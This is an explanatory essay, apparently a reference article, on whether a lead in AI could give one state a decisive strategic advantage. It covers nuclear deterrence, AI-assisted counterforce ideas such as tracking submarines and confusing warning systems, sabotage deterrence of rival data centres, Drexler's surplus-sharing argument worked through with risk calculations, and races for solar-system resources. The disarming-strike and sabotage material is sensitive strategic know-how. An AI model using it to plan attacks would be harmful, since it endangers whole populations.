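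Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which reportedly influenced American policymakers, applied it to the race with China. In this argument, which is part of the dominance doctrine, a lead of months can grow until nobody can close it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, AGI would automate most or all labour, and the leader would use the resulting wealth and technology to gain military superiority.

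Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project might also outmanoeuvre other governments without using force, or use sabotage or persuasion to stop them from building superintelligence. The note calls all this speculative, and it describes ways for other countries to resist. They could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts that the leader needed to make chips, until it gave them a copy of its AI.

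*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have much better drones, for example, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat the nuclear weapons too, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it wanted. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly let the United States dictate to China or Russia, or let either of them dictate to the United States.

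### Why nuclear weapons limit what a leader can demand

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to do terrible damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. They think that as long as nuclear powers keep this capability, a lead in AI will not necessarily allow one of them to dominate another completely. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, but America can push Russia only so far on matters that Russia would risk nuclear war over.

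The political scientist James Fearon goes further in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Despite its superiority, America has not even been able to make North Korea stop developing those weapons. This is evidence against the view that a lead in AI would let America shut down a Chinese AI programme.

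Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. A Chinese government that believed its survival depended on its AI programme would presumably accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

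### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

To escape this limit, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the rival from ordering their use, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make this possible.

Submarines are probably the hardest target. The leader would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale suggests launching many radar satellites to look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites could use lasers to find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow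 them.

Winter-Levy doubts that the leader could track its rivals' submarines reliably enough. Underwater drones can't travel for long, and a rival could jam the leader's sensors or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines. He admits that the Americans were quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, but says this was because they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The leader would also need to find every submarine at the same time, since a single one might carry as many as 200 warheads.

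Russia and China both carry missiles on large trucks called mobile launchers, which they hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. The launchers are easy to destroy once found, and Pimpale thinks the radar satellites used to search for submarines could find them too. Russia or China could respond by building many decoys.

Missile silos don't move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and the country under attack may fire its missiles before the attacker's arrive. Pimpale proposes firing missiles from submarines on a low path, so that they cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He also thinks AI could find weaknesses in warning systems that the attacker could use to confuse or delay the response.

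An attack on the rival's command system would aim to prevent an order to fire. Fearon expects nuclear powers to keep these systems more strictly separate from outside networks and to protect radio messages with codes on paper. Even a successful attack would probably give the leader only a limited time to destroy the weapons. A frightened country could also automate its response, as the Soviet Union did with a system called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes such systems as a way to guarantee that a country retaliates after a first strike cripples its command system. They would make a disarming attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely.

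The leader could tolerate a few mistakes if it had very good missile defences. Pimpale envisions tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an American idea from the 1980s that was too expensive at the time. Fearon replies that the other side could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also do without missiles by smuggling small bombs into the leader's country in advance or hiding them on the seabed. He points out that governments already fail to keep out large quantities of drugs. An AI might be able to catch all the smugglers, but the leader would have to be sure that it had.

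The leader could not rehearse any of this against the real enemy. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to go right. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

### Whether cheap weapons would change this

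Pimpale replies that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but far too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, so a country can build missiles much more cheaply than its rival can stop them. He predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and assumes that the country behind in AI would not get the same savings. If interceptors cost $100,000, missile defence would make sense.

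However, he predicts a tenfold fall in cost, and a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring the cost of an interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. Since interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth, the leader would need many of them for each missile, and missile defence would still cost more than the missiles.

Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much AI might save them. They spend between 31% and 51% of their money on producing what they sell, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale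 notes that production includes some office work and that much of the price of components pays for earlier research. But production also includes technicians' wages and materials, and he says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

Cheap weapons would also take time to build, and other countries would notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit. They could expand their arsenals, hide weapons in new places or attack the leader's AI projects before it was ready. Pimpale accepts that they would have these options but thinks a large enough gap in AI would eventually make keeping up too expensive.

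These arguments only cover weapons that people can already describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon sets aside powers such as reliable mind control, arguing that a world with such powers would have bigger worries than nuclear weapons. That is reasonable when planning nuclear forces, but Fearon thereby concedes the point to anyone who thinks a superintelligence might be that persuasive. Lalwani also says that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusion, because other countries might have no time to respond.

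If technology advances at anything like today's speed, a leader that is a year or two ahead probably couldn't disarm China or Russia. The argument that it could control its rivals depends on a technological leap so large that nobody can predict what it would make possible.

### Doubts that AGI gives a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who want to race pay too little attention to how far ahead the winner would need to be. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country with level 30 AI might be able to overpower a country with level 15, but that doesn't mean it could overpower one with level 29. On this view, reaching AGI first would give a country control over its rivals only if it could then get many levels ahead.

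They give several reasons why this would be hard. Earlier general-purpose technologies did not usually lead to military dominance quickly, and a country would still have to manufacture large numbers of drones and other weapons. Followers can also steal the leader's models. On a security scale from one to five, AI companies are generally thought to be at two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined effort by a powerful state. Improving by two levels would probably take much longer than a few months. A country that saw its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

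Being much stronger than a rival may not be enough to control it either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases are evidence that a leader would struggle to impose its values on China. They are weaker evidence against a narrower aim, such as stopping China from training advanced AI, because that would not require the leader to run the country.

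The possibility of an intelligence explosion is the best argument against most of these doubts. The leader could advance through many levels while its rivals remained at one. A stolen model would soon be out of date, and the thief would need enough chips to run it. The leader could also use its AI to improve its own security before anyone stole a model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. This is a good reason not to start an explosion, but it doesn't refute their opponents' claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage to a country that keeps control of it.

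They also use a simple game to show how their doubts affect a country's decision to race. Each of two countries gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. They first suppose that a country racing alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. To account for the chance that winning brings no decisive advantage, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

In the new game, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better when the rival races. If the doubts lowered the value of winning a little more, holding back would be the better choice against a rival who also held back. Those who raise the doubts have a stronger argument that the game leaves out. They think a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race,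 whereas the table treats the two decisions as independent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate the world, but they conclude that its rivals would not let it gain that control. A state that rushed to build superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and have power over its rivals. The rivals would have reason to stop the project to prevent either outcome.

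They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could begin by secretly interfering with the rival's AI training. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers, or even fire missiles at its data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already close to this position, since large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what goes on inside.

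As precedents, they mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Leaders do consider stopping a rival before it becomes too strong, but that doesn't mean they can be relied on to do it.

For the threat to work, states need to know what would provoke an attack and whether anyone has done it. That is harder with AI than with missiles, because much of the progress comes from better methods that a spy satellite can't see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for other governments to watch the project and sabotage it. Governments may also develop the means of sabotage too late.

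Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if security improved enough to keep out hackers and saboteurs, governments could threaten rival data centres only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there, and start a nuclear war. They also expect deterrence to weaken, because better chips and methods will eventually allow people to build dangerous AI without enormous data centres. They still think deterrence may be worth considering as a way to gain time.

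It is also unclear whether governments would carry out the threat. Many officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself very fast. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that if China is pursuing a fast-follow strategy, it may not want to wreck the American projects it hopes to copy.

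A lead in AI might also make the threat of sabotage one-sided. MAIM requires each state to be able to sabotage the others, but the leader would probably have the best hackers and the best defences. It could then protect its own project while disrupting everyone else's, which would help it keep its lead. The followers' threats would be most useful early on, before they could be sure there was anything to stop.

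*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race goes. A country that can secure itself this way has less to fear from coming second and less reason to attack whoever is first.

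### What the nuclear monopoly did for America

The United States had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, from July 1945 to August 1949. In those four years, no rival could have responded to an American nuclear attack with its own nuclear weapons, so the obstacles that Fearon describes did not exist.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan. It may also have discouraged Stalin from attacking Western Europe, although nobody knows whether he would have attacked without it. But it did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that summer Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The blockade lasted almost a year, and the Americans and their allies had to fly in supplies.

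The United States also tried to negotiate a ban. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had given the Soviets a strong reason to build a bomb quickly, and spies in the American programme helped them catch up.

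The mathematician John von Neumann, like Russell, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. Gwern thinks such a plan could in theory have preserved America's supremacy, but says it was never going to happen. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves what would come next as soon as they learned that Germany and Japan had no serious atomic bomb programmes.

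The comparison is imperfect because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. A superintelligence might give its owner far more power than that and make the power easier to use. Killing millions of people in peacetime was unthinkable to most American leaders, but Forethought imagines disarming other countries without bloodshed, and Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could cut deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands. A government that refused to do what von Neumann wanted might accept one of these options. The years from 1945 to 1949 therefore better support the claim that a monopoly does not automatically bring control than the claim that no future leader would try to take it.

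### What a lasting win would require

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disarm all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Even disarming them would not secure the leader's position permanently, because the disarmed countries would still have scientists and computers, and a stronger reason than ever to build their own superintelligence.

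The leader would have to find every such project and stop it, in China, in friendly countries and among its own companies. This would become harder as AI became cheaper to build. If the number of chips needed for a given AI system halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about a hundred in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary office buildings, not just a few enormous data centres.

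A small project might not matter much if the leader's own AI had advanced another ten years, but a country can be far ahead and still be vulnerable. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons than about one great power conquering another. A superior army would not stop a pathogen, so the leader would need either defences against anything a weaker AI could design or the power to prevent anyone from building such an AI.

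The leader would also have to keep this up through changes of government, and for much longer than the year Gwern begins with. Forethought describes the first AGI project as a possible world government. A state that could decide who was allowed to build advanced AI anywhere would already be one in that respect. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over what its AI systems did. The people who wanted their country to win might have no more control over that board than the country's foreign rivals did.

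## Does a very large surplus make a bigger share worth less?

Alexander expects so much surplus that nobody will find its division worth fighting over. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already made a more exact version of this argument. He gave a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* at a London conference in 2018 and wrote an essay with the same title in 2024. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, which in economics is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler thinks AI could make possible futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

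### From fixed resources to a thousandfold increase

Suppose two people, companies or states, A and B, each start with half a unit of resources. If the total never grows, A can gain only what B loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

Now suppose the total grows by 50%, to 1.5. A and B could have 0.75 each. If A took all the growth, it would have 1 and B would still have 0.5. But if A took 90% of the total, it would have 1.35 and B would have 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. Each side could therefore gain a lot by being greedy, and would have good reason to fear that its rival would be.

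If the total grows from 1 to 1,000, an equal split gives A and B 500 each. If A took 90% instead, B would have reason to resent it but would still have 100, which is two hundred times its original 0.5.

A's extra resources would also be worth less to A. Drexler assumes diminishing marginal utility, meaning each further unit of a resource is worth less to its owner than the one before. He illustrates this with a logarithm, where every doubling of A's resources adds the same utility. Going from 0.5 to 500 takes about ten doublings, and going from 500 to 900 takes less than one more. An equal share therefore gives A 92% of the utility it would gain by taking 90% of the resources. When the total grows by only half, an equal share gives A 41% of the utility it would gain by taking 90%.

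The last step in the argument is that "greed brings risk". If A tries to take nearly everything, B will probably resist, and A could lose more in the conflict than the extra share is worth. Drexler concludes that A should aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair, though not necessarily equal. He imagines billionaires remaining the richest and building starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

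### How much risk would a bigger share justify?

Drexler doesn't put a number on the risk, so the calculations that follow are this reference's own. Suppose A can safely have half of the new total or try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, A goes back to the 0.5 it started with. Let G be the factor by which the total grows and p the chance of failure. Under logarithmic utility, the attempt is worth making if

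(1 − p) × ln(0.9G) + p × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5G)

This is the same as

p < ln(1.8) / ln(1.8G)

A should be willing to accept a failure risk of up to 59% if the total grows 1.5-fold, but only up to 7.8% if it grows a thousandfold.

The answer depends heavily on the utility function. Under linear utility, twice the resources are twice as good. Under another common function, −1/c, where c is the amount of resources, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

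A failed attempt could also destroy A, so the calculation needs a value for survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. The last two columns of the table give death a utility of zero and use Jones's ratio for A's starting position. Each figure is the highest chance of failure that A should accept.

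| Utility | 1.5-fold growth, failure returns A to the start | Thousandfold growth, failure returns A to the start | 1.5-fold growth, failure destroys A | Thousandfold growth, failure destroys A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71% | 44% | 16% | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 59% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| −1/c | 47% | 0.04% | 4.5% | 0.006% |

Under linear utility, a larger surplus makes A more willing to risk destruction, because the life it already has becomes unimportant compared with the resources it could win. Under logarithmic utility, a larger surplus makes A more careful, but only halves the risk of destruction that A would accept. A already valued survival much more than a bigger share when the total had grown by only half.

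A risk of 7.8% is not tiny, so a government that was 95% sure of success, and expected to lose nothing it already had if it failed, should still try to take 90%. But a failed attempt to disarm a nuclear power would probably leave the attacker much worse off than before.

The calculation also assumes that A can safely have half, which abundance doesn't guarantee. If an agreement to share had a 10% chance of collapsing and leaving A with 0.5, A should accept a risk of up to 17% in trying for 90%.

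### What happens to the loser

Under logarithmic utility, going from 50% to 90% of the total adds ln(1.8), or about 0.59, to utility, however large the total is. A larger surplus makes A more careful only because A has more to lose if it fails, so the argument works only if A would lose most of the surplus by failing.

Suppose instead that the loser gets 10% of the new total. Whether the total has grown 1.5-fold or a thousandfold, A should then accept a risk of failure of up to 27% under logarithmic utility, 50% under linear utility and 10% under −1/c. If both sides expect to share in the growth even after losing, a larger surplus gives them no extra reason to avoid a contest. Challenging a rival is also safer if that rival is known to share generously after winning.

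So Drexler's argument is a stronger case against wars than against commercial races. A war between great powers could destroy the factories and data centres that would have produced the surplus. But a company that loses a race to build the best model might still make money from a slightly worse one, and its owners would benefit from growth in the rest of the economy. They could count on a share of the surplus anyway and compete hard for a larger one.

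### Making the choice once, in advance

Under logarithmic utility, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year is as valuable as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler partly concedes that this is a problem. He points out that most people with $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. He takes this to mean that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they judge it.

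If these people are right about what the money would do for them, utility flattens faster than a logarithm, and the argument is stronger than Drexler makes it. But the second hundred million may seem unimportant only to people who don't yet have the first. Someone used to $100 million a year might care about doubling it, and might then want to reopen an agreement that had seemed generous.

This is why Drexler insists that the parties must make a single decision about the whole expansion. He says the world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and at that rate would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Nobody makes one decision about the next 200 years of growth, but governments could decide about all of it together if AI brought it within a decade or two.

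A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If A and B contested each doubling separately, and A lost only the latest one when an attempt failed, A should accept a risk of failure of up to 46% each time under logarithmic utility. In a single contest over all ten, A should accept at most 7.8%. Two parties who decide one doubling at a time can therefore keep fighting through all ten, even though neither would have fought if they had considered the whole increase at the start.

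Governments also need to know that the increase is coming. A government that expected the total to grow by only half would accept a risk of 59%, when it should have accepted 7.8%. A government that shared most economists' doubts about very fast growth would see little reason to change how it treats its rivals. Each side must also believe that the other expects the surplus, or it will prepare for a greedy opponent.

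Drexler's talk is mostly about this difficulty. He complains that the technologies officials find credible "do not overlap" with those that physics and engineering show to be realistic. He wants researchers and unofficial diplomats to begin with possibilities that officials can already take seriously, such as very cheap solar power rather than the energy output of the whole sun. They could draft agreements on these assumptions and have them ready when AI forces governments to reconsider. He thinks a conflict over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd by then.

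Foresight may not always help, since a country that sees a rival about to become much stronger could also be tempted to attack early. Drexler's proposal works only if governments believe in the surplus and expect to get a decent part of it.

### How fast does extra income lose its value?

Economists describe the curve with a number called the elasticity of marginal utility, η. Doubling someone's income divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^η. The elasticity is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility, and 2 for −1/c.

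*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six surveys of self-reported happiness to estimate the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as income rises. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and the estimates were all between 1.19 and 1.34. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials use to compare costs and benefits at different times, mentions a later estimate of 1.5 but assumes 1.0.

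Researchers also estimate the elasticity from how people behave when their income is at risk, because in the standard models it also measures how much someone dislikes gambling with what they have. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies and found that publication bias had made the published figures too high on average. After they corrected for this, the average was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

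Most of these figures suggest that utility flattens at least as fast as a logarithm. If the total grew a thousandfold and failure returned A to its starting point, the highest risk A could accept would be between 1.9% and 3.7% using the estimates from the happiness surveys, and 0.8% using an elasticity of 1.5. These numbers are less exact than they look. Hammitt (2026) points out that economists have no objective way to compare wellbeing between people, and that every method of estimating the elasticity relies on strong assumptions.

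Studies of wellbeing also find that more money still matters as people get richer. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found that wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was as steep for high earners as for low earners, whereas some earlier research had suggested that wellbeing levels off above $75,000 a year. More money doesn't seem to help people who are well off but unhappy, an exception Killingsworth later studied with Barbara Mellers and others (Fortune, 2025).

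Killingsworth extended the comparison to very rich people in *Money and Happiness* (2024). He compared 33,269 Americans with a wide range of incomes to two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, people with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7 on average, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle-income and low-income people.

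In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues found less of a difference among the rich. In their two samples of more than four thousand millionaires, the wealthier ones were modestly happier, and only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other. None of this proves that the money caused the happiness. Some rich people may also be satisfied because they have more than their neighbours, and a surplus that made everyone equally rich would not give them that advantage.

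A thousandfold surplus goes far beyond what these studies cover. Someone who now lives on $100,000 a year would have $100 million a year to spend. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are only about 50 times as high as those in the least developed countries. Survey data can't show whether the hundredth or thousandth multiple of today's income is worth anything to the person who gets it.

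This uncertainty also affects how much risk to take to create the surplus. Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Under logarithmic utility, people should run it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With an elasticity of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. The faster utility flattens, the less both a bigger share and the surplus itself are worth. Someone who tells governments not to fight over the surplus because they will all have plenty should therefore also be less willing to take risks to create it.

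### Do governments and companies care about money in the same way?

These estimates describe individuals and households. A government that cared equally about all its citizens and divided its resources among them would value extra consumption roughly as they do. But governments also spend money on weapons and prestige, and some leaders want to spread a religion or a political system. For that goal, twice the resources might be twice as good.

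Resources also help a state protect itself. If A had 90% of everything, B's people could live in great comfort and still be unable to stop A from taking the remaining 10%. Drexler recognises this problem, saying that the wish for power over others "remains problematic". He believes that countries could use AI to build purely defensive weapons and security systems, so that one country's wealth would not threaten another. He leaves the details for further work. Without such systems, a state could want a bigger share for safety even if its citizens had no use for more consumption.

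A company behaves more like a party with linear utility, at least when the stakes are ordinary. Its shareholders usually own many other things, so a gain or loss at one company changes their total wealth only a little. They want the company to take any gamble that pays well on average, such as building a new factory. This would stop being true if the company might end up with 90% of the world's output. Success would then make its shareholders so rich that they, too, should care much less about the last part of the gain. They should therefore not judge an attempt to take over the world economy by its average payoff alone.

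Leaders may also have different incentives from the people they represent. A president or chief executive could become famous if the attempt succeeded, while citizens or shareholders would bear most of the losses if it failed. This difference matters less in a war that would kill the leader too, but in a trade dispute or commercial race, a leader might reasonably take risks that would be a mistake for everyone else.

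The evidence on diminishing utility is therefore a better guide to what a government should want for its citizens than to what it will do. It gives citizens good reason to object if their leaders risk a safe share of a vast surplus to get a larger one.

### Knowledge, cures and other things people can share

So far the calculation has treated the surplus as a rival good like land, which A and B have to divide. But much of what AI produces might be non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at the same time, as they can a recipe. Cures, scientific discoveries, software and designs for better machines are all non-rival.

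Drexler mentions that goods both parties can have in full reduce the incentive for conflict, but he doesn't work out by how much. Suppose the total grows from 1 to 1,000, and half of the new total is knowledge that both parties can have in full. If they split the rest equally, each would have 250 in rival goods and 500 in shared ones. If A took 90% of the rival goods, it would have 950 instead of 750. Under logarithmic utility, the highest chance of failure A should accept to get that larger share is 3.1%, compared with 7.8% if all the goods were rival. This assumes that failure would still return A to its starting position.

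But if the knowledge spreads to everyone regardless of who wins, A would still have about 500 after a failure, and should accept a risk of up to 37%. Shared knowledge makes winning less valuable and losing less harmful, and under these assumptions the second effect is much larger.

Cures may be the most valuable non-rival goods. Jones observes that extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, since a person can't enjoy a tenth house much but can enjoy another healthy year. In a second version of his model, he asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With an elasticity of 2, the answer is 4.9%, which rises to 29% if the AI also halves death rates, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%.

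If this is right, everyone could have a large part of what people would want from advanced AI without taking it from anyone else. If a Chinese discovery let Americans live to 200, they would have no medical reason to wish that America had made it. But they would have a very strong reason to care whether China shared it, because being 500 times richer would do little to make up for dying a century earlier than people in China.

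People who share a goal can also benefit from each other's spending on it. If two governments both want to end malaria, each benefits when the other pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that such goals could attract much more money than people's weak interest in them would suggest. If someone moves a dollar from a private aim to a shared one, and many others who think similarly do the same, the shared aim gets far more than one dollar. The effect could be enormous with a vast number of similar decision makers, but with two rival governments it would at most double the money, and only if their decisions were correlated.

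The owner of a non-rival good can still keep others from using it. A company can patent a drug, keep a manufacturing process secret or keep an AI model closed. It usually does this to charge more, which would matter less to an owner who was already extremely rich. But a government might withhold a cure to make another country obey it, for instance, and greater wealth would not remove that reason.

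Keeping others out also becomes harder over time, because patents expire and cures spread as other technologies do. A country with capable AI and its own laboratories could probably reproduce most discoveries after a delay, though people would die in the meantime. It would still need rival goods, such as factories to make the drugs and chips to run the software. A country with none of these would depend on the owner for both the medicine and the knowledge of how to make it.

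## What would still be worth competing for?

Some of what people want would stay scarce even if energy, machines and knowledge became very cheap. Only one country can be the most powerful, and two governments can't both decide what happens to the same star. Energy would also run out eventually.

### How long the surplus could keep growing

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of it. If energy use grew in proportion to output, an economy that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth could grow about two billion times larger before it used all of the Sun's energy. That is only about 31 doublings, which would take 31 years if the economy doubled every year, or more than 600 years at the 3.5% annual growth that Drexler takes as normal. Starting from the 20 trillion watts or so that people use today would add only about 13 doublings.

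Expanding to other stars wouldn't postpone the limit for long. After another 31 yearly doublings, the economy would need two billion suns, but even light would have reached only the few hundred stars within 31 light years. People might keep getting more out of each unit of energy, so living standards could keep rising for a while. But anyone who wanted as much energy or matter as possible would have to claim it before others did or eventually take it from them.

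### Claiming the solar system

Davidson suggests that a leader could use space to make its advantage permanent. In the Forethought essay's example, the United States has 90% of world output and takes 90% of the solar system's resources. Other countries could match its technology later and still have only a tenth of the resources. The philosopher William MacAskill also mentions this danger in *How to make the future better*, and thinks a single company might do the same.

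Davidson is less sure that a leader could take more than its existing share, and he leaves the question open. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others foresaw that letting it have everything would leave them at its mercy. It might get more if it reassured them by binding itself to respect their sovereignty, or if arriving first gave it a large advantage.

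In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how quickly people could begin such an expansion. They considered what physics allows, not what anyone is likely to do, because they wanted to show that the absence of any sign of aliens is even more puzzling than people had thought. In their plan, robots start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and make it into thin mirrors around the Sun, which power more mining. Turning rock into a working mirror takes five years, but on their assumptions each square metre of mirror collects enough energy in that time to launch the material for more than six hundred others. The robots use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong guessed that the whole world working together could build the first square kilometre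 of panels in about 15 years.

Spreading further would then take very little of the Sun's energy. If the self-copying machines weighed 30 grams each, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send two fusion-powered probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies. If they weighed 500 tonnes each, the same launches would take 11,400 years of output.

Jordan Stone adapts the plan in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, using asteroids instead of Mercury, and argues that whoever started first would be hard to catch. By his calculation, a rival who started four years late would need eighty times the first mover's initial investment to catch up. The first mover might also pretend to be running an ordinary asteroid mine for some years, though Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working. Anyone who built collectors closer to the Sun could block sunlight from reaching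 everyone else's.

The first mover's final share would depend on how many times its industry doubled during its lead. Suppose two countries expand at the same rate, keep whatever they reach and don't attack each other. If the leader is n doublings ahead, it ends up with 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) of everything. A six-month lead gives it 59% if industry doubles every year, but 98% if industry doubles every month.

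A follower might not let this happen. One reader of Stone's essay objected that a country able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, so its rivals would already be expanding as fast as they could and nobody would get a four-year head start. Davidson suspected that growth on Earth might decide the outcome before anyone got far into space. Another reader pointed out that almost none of the necessary technology exists, and that a project big enough to develop it would be hard to hide. A nuclear power that saw its rival preparing to take 98% of the solar system would also have time to demand a share.

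The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from making any part of space their territory, including the Moon and planets, by claiming, occupying or using it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on other worlds. It is much less clear on whether a company may mine an asteroid and sell the metal. American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles the United States has agreed with its partners, allow this. Stone adds that few people objected when Japan and the United States brought back asteroid samples and kept them, and that collecting sunlight in space is already legal. A country could therefore use most of the Sun's energy without claiming to own any part of space. If the treaty did get in the way, the country could withdraw with a year's notice.

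### Rank and power

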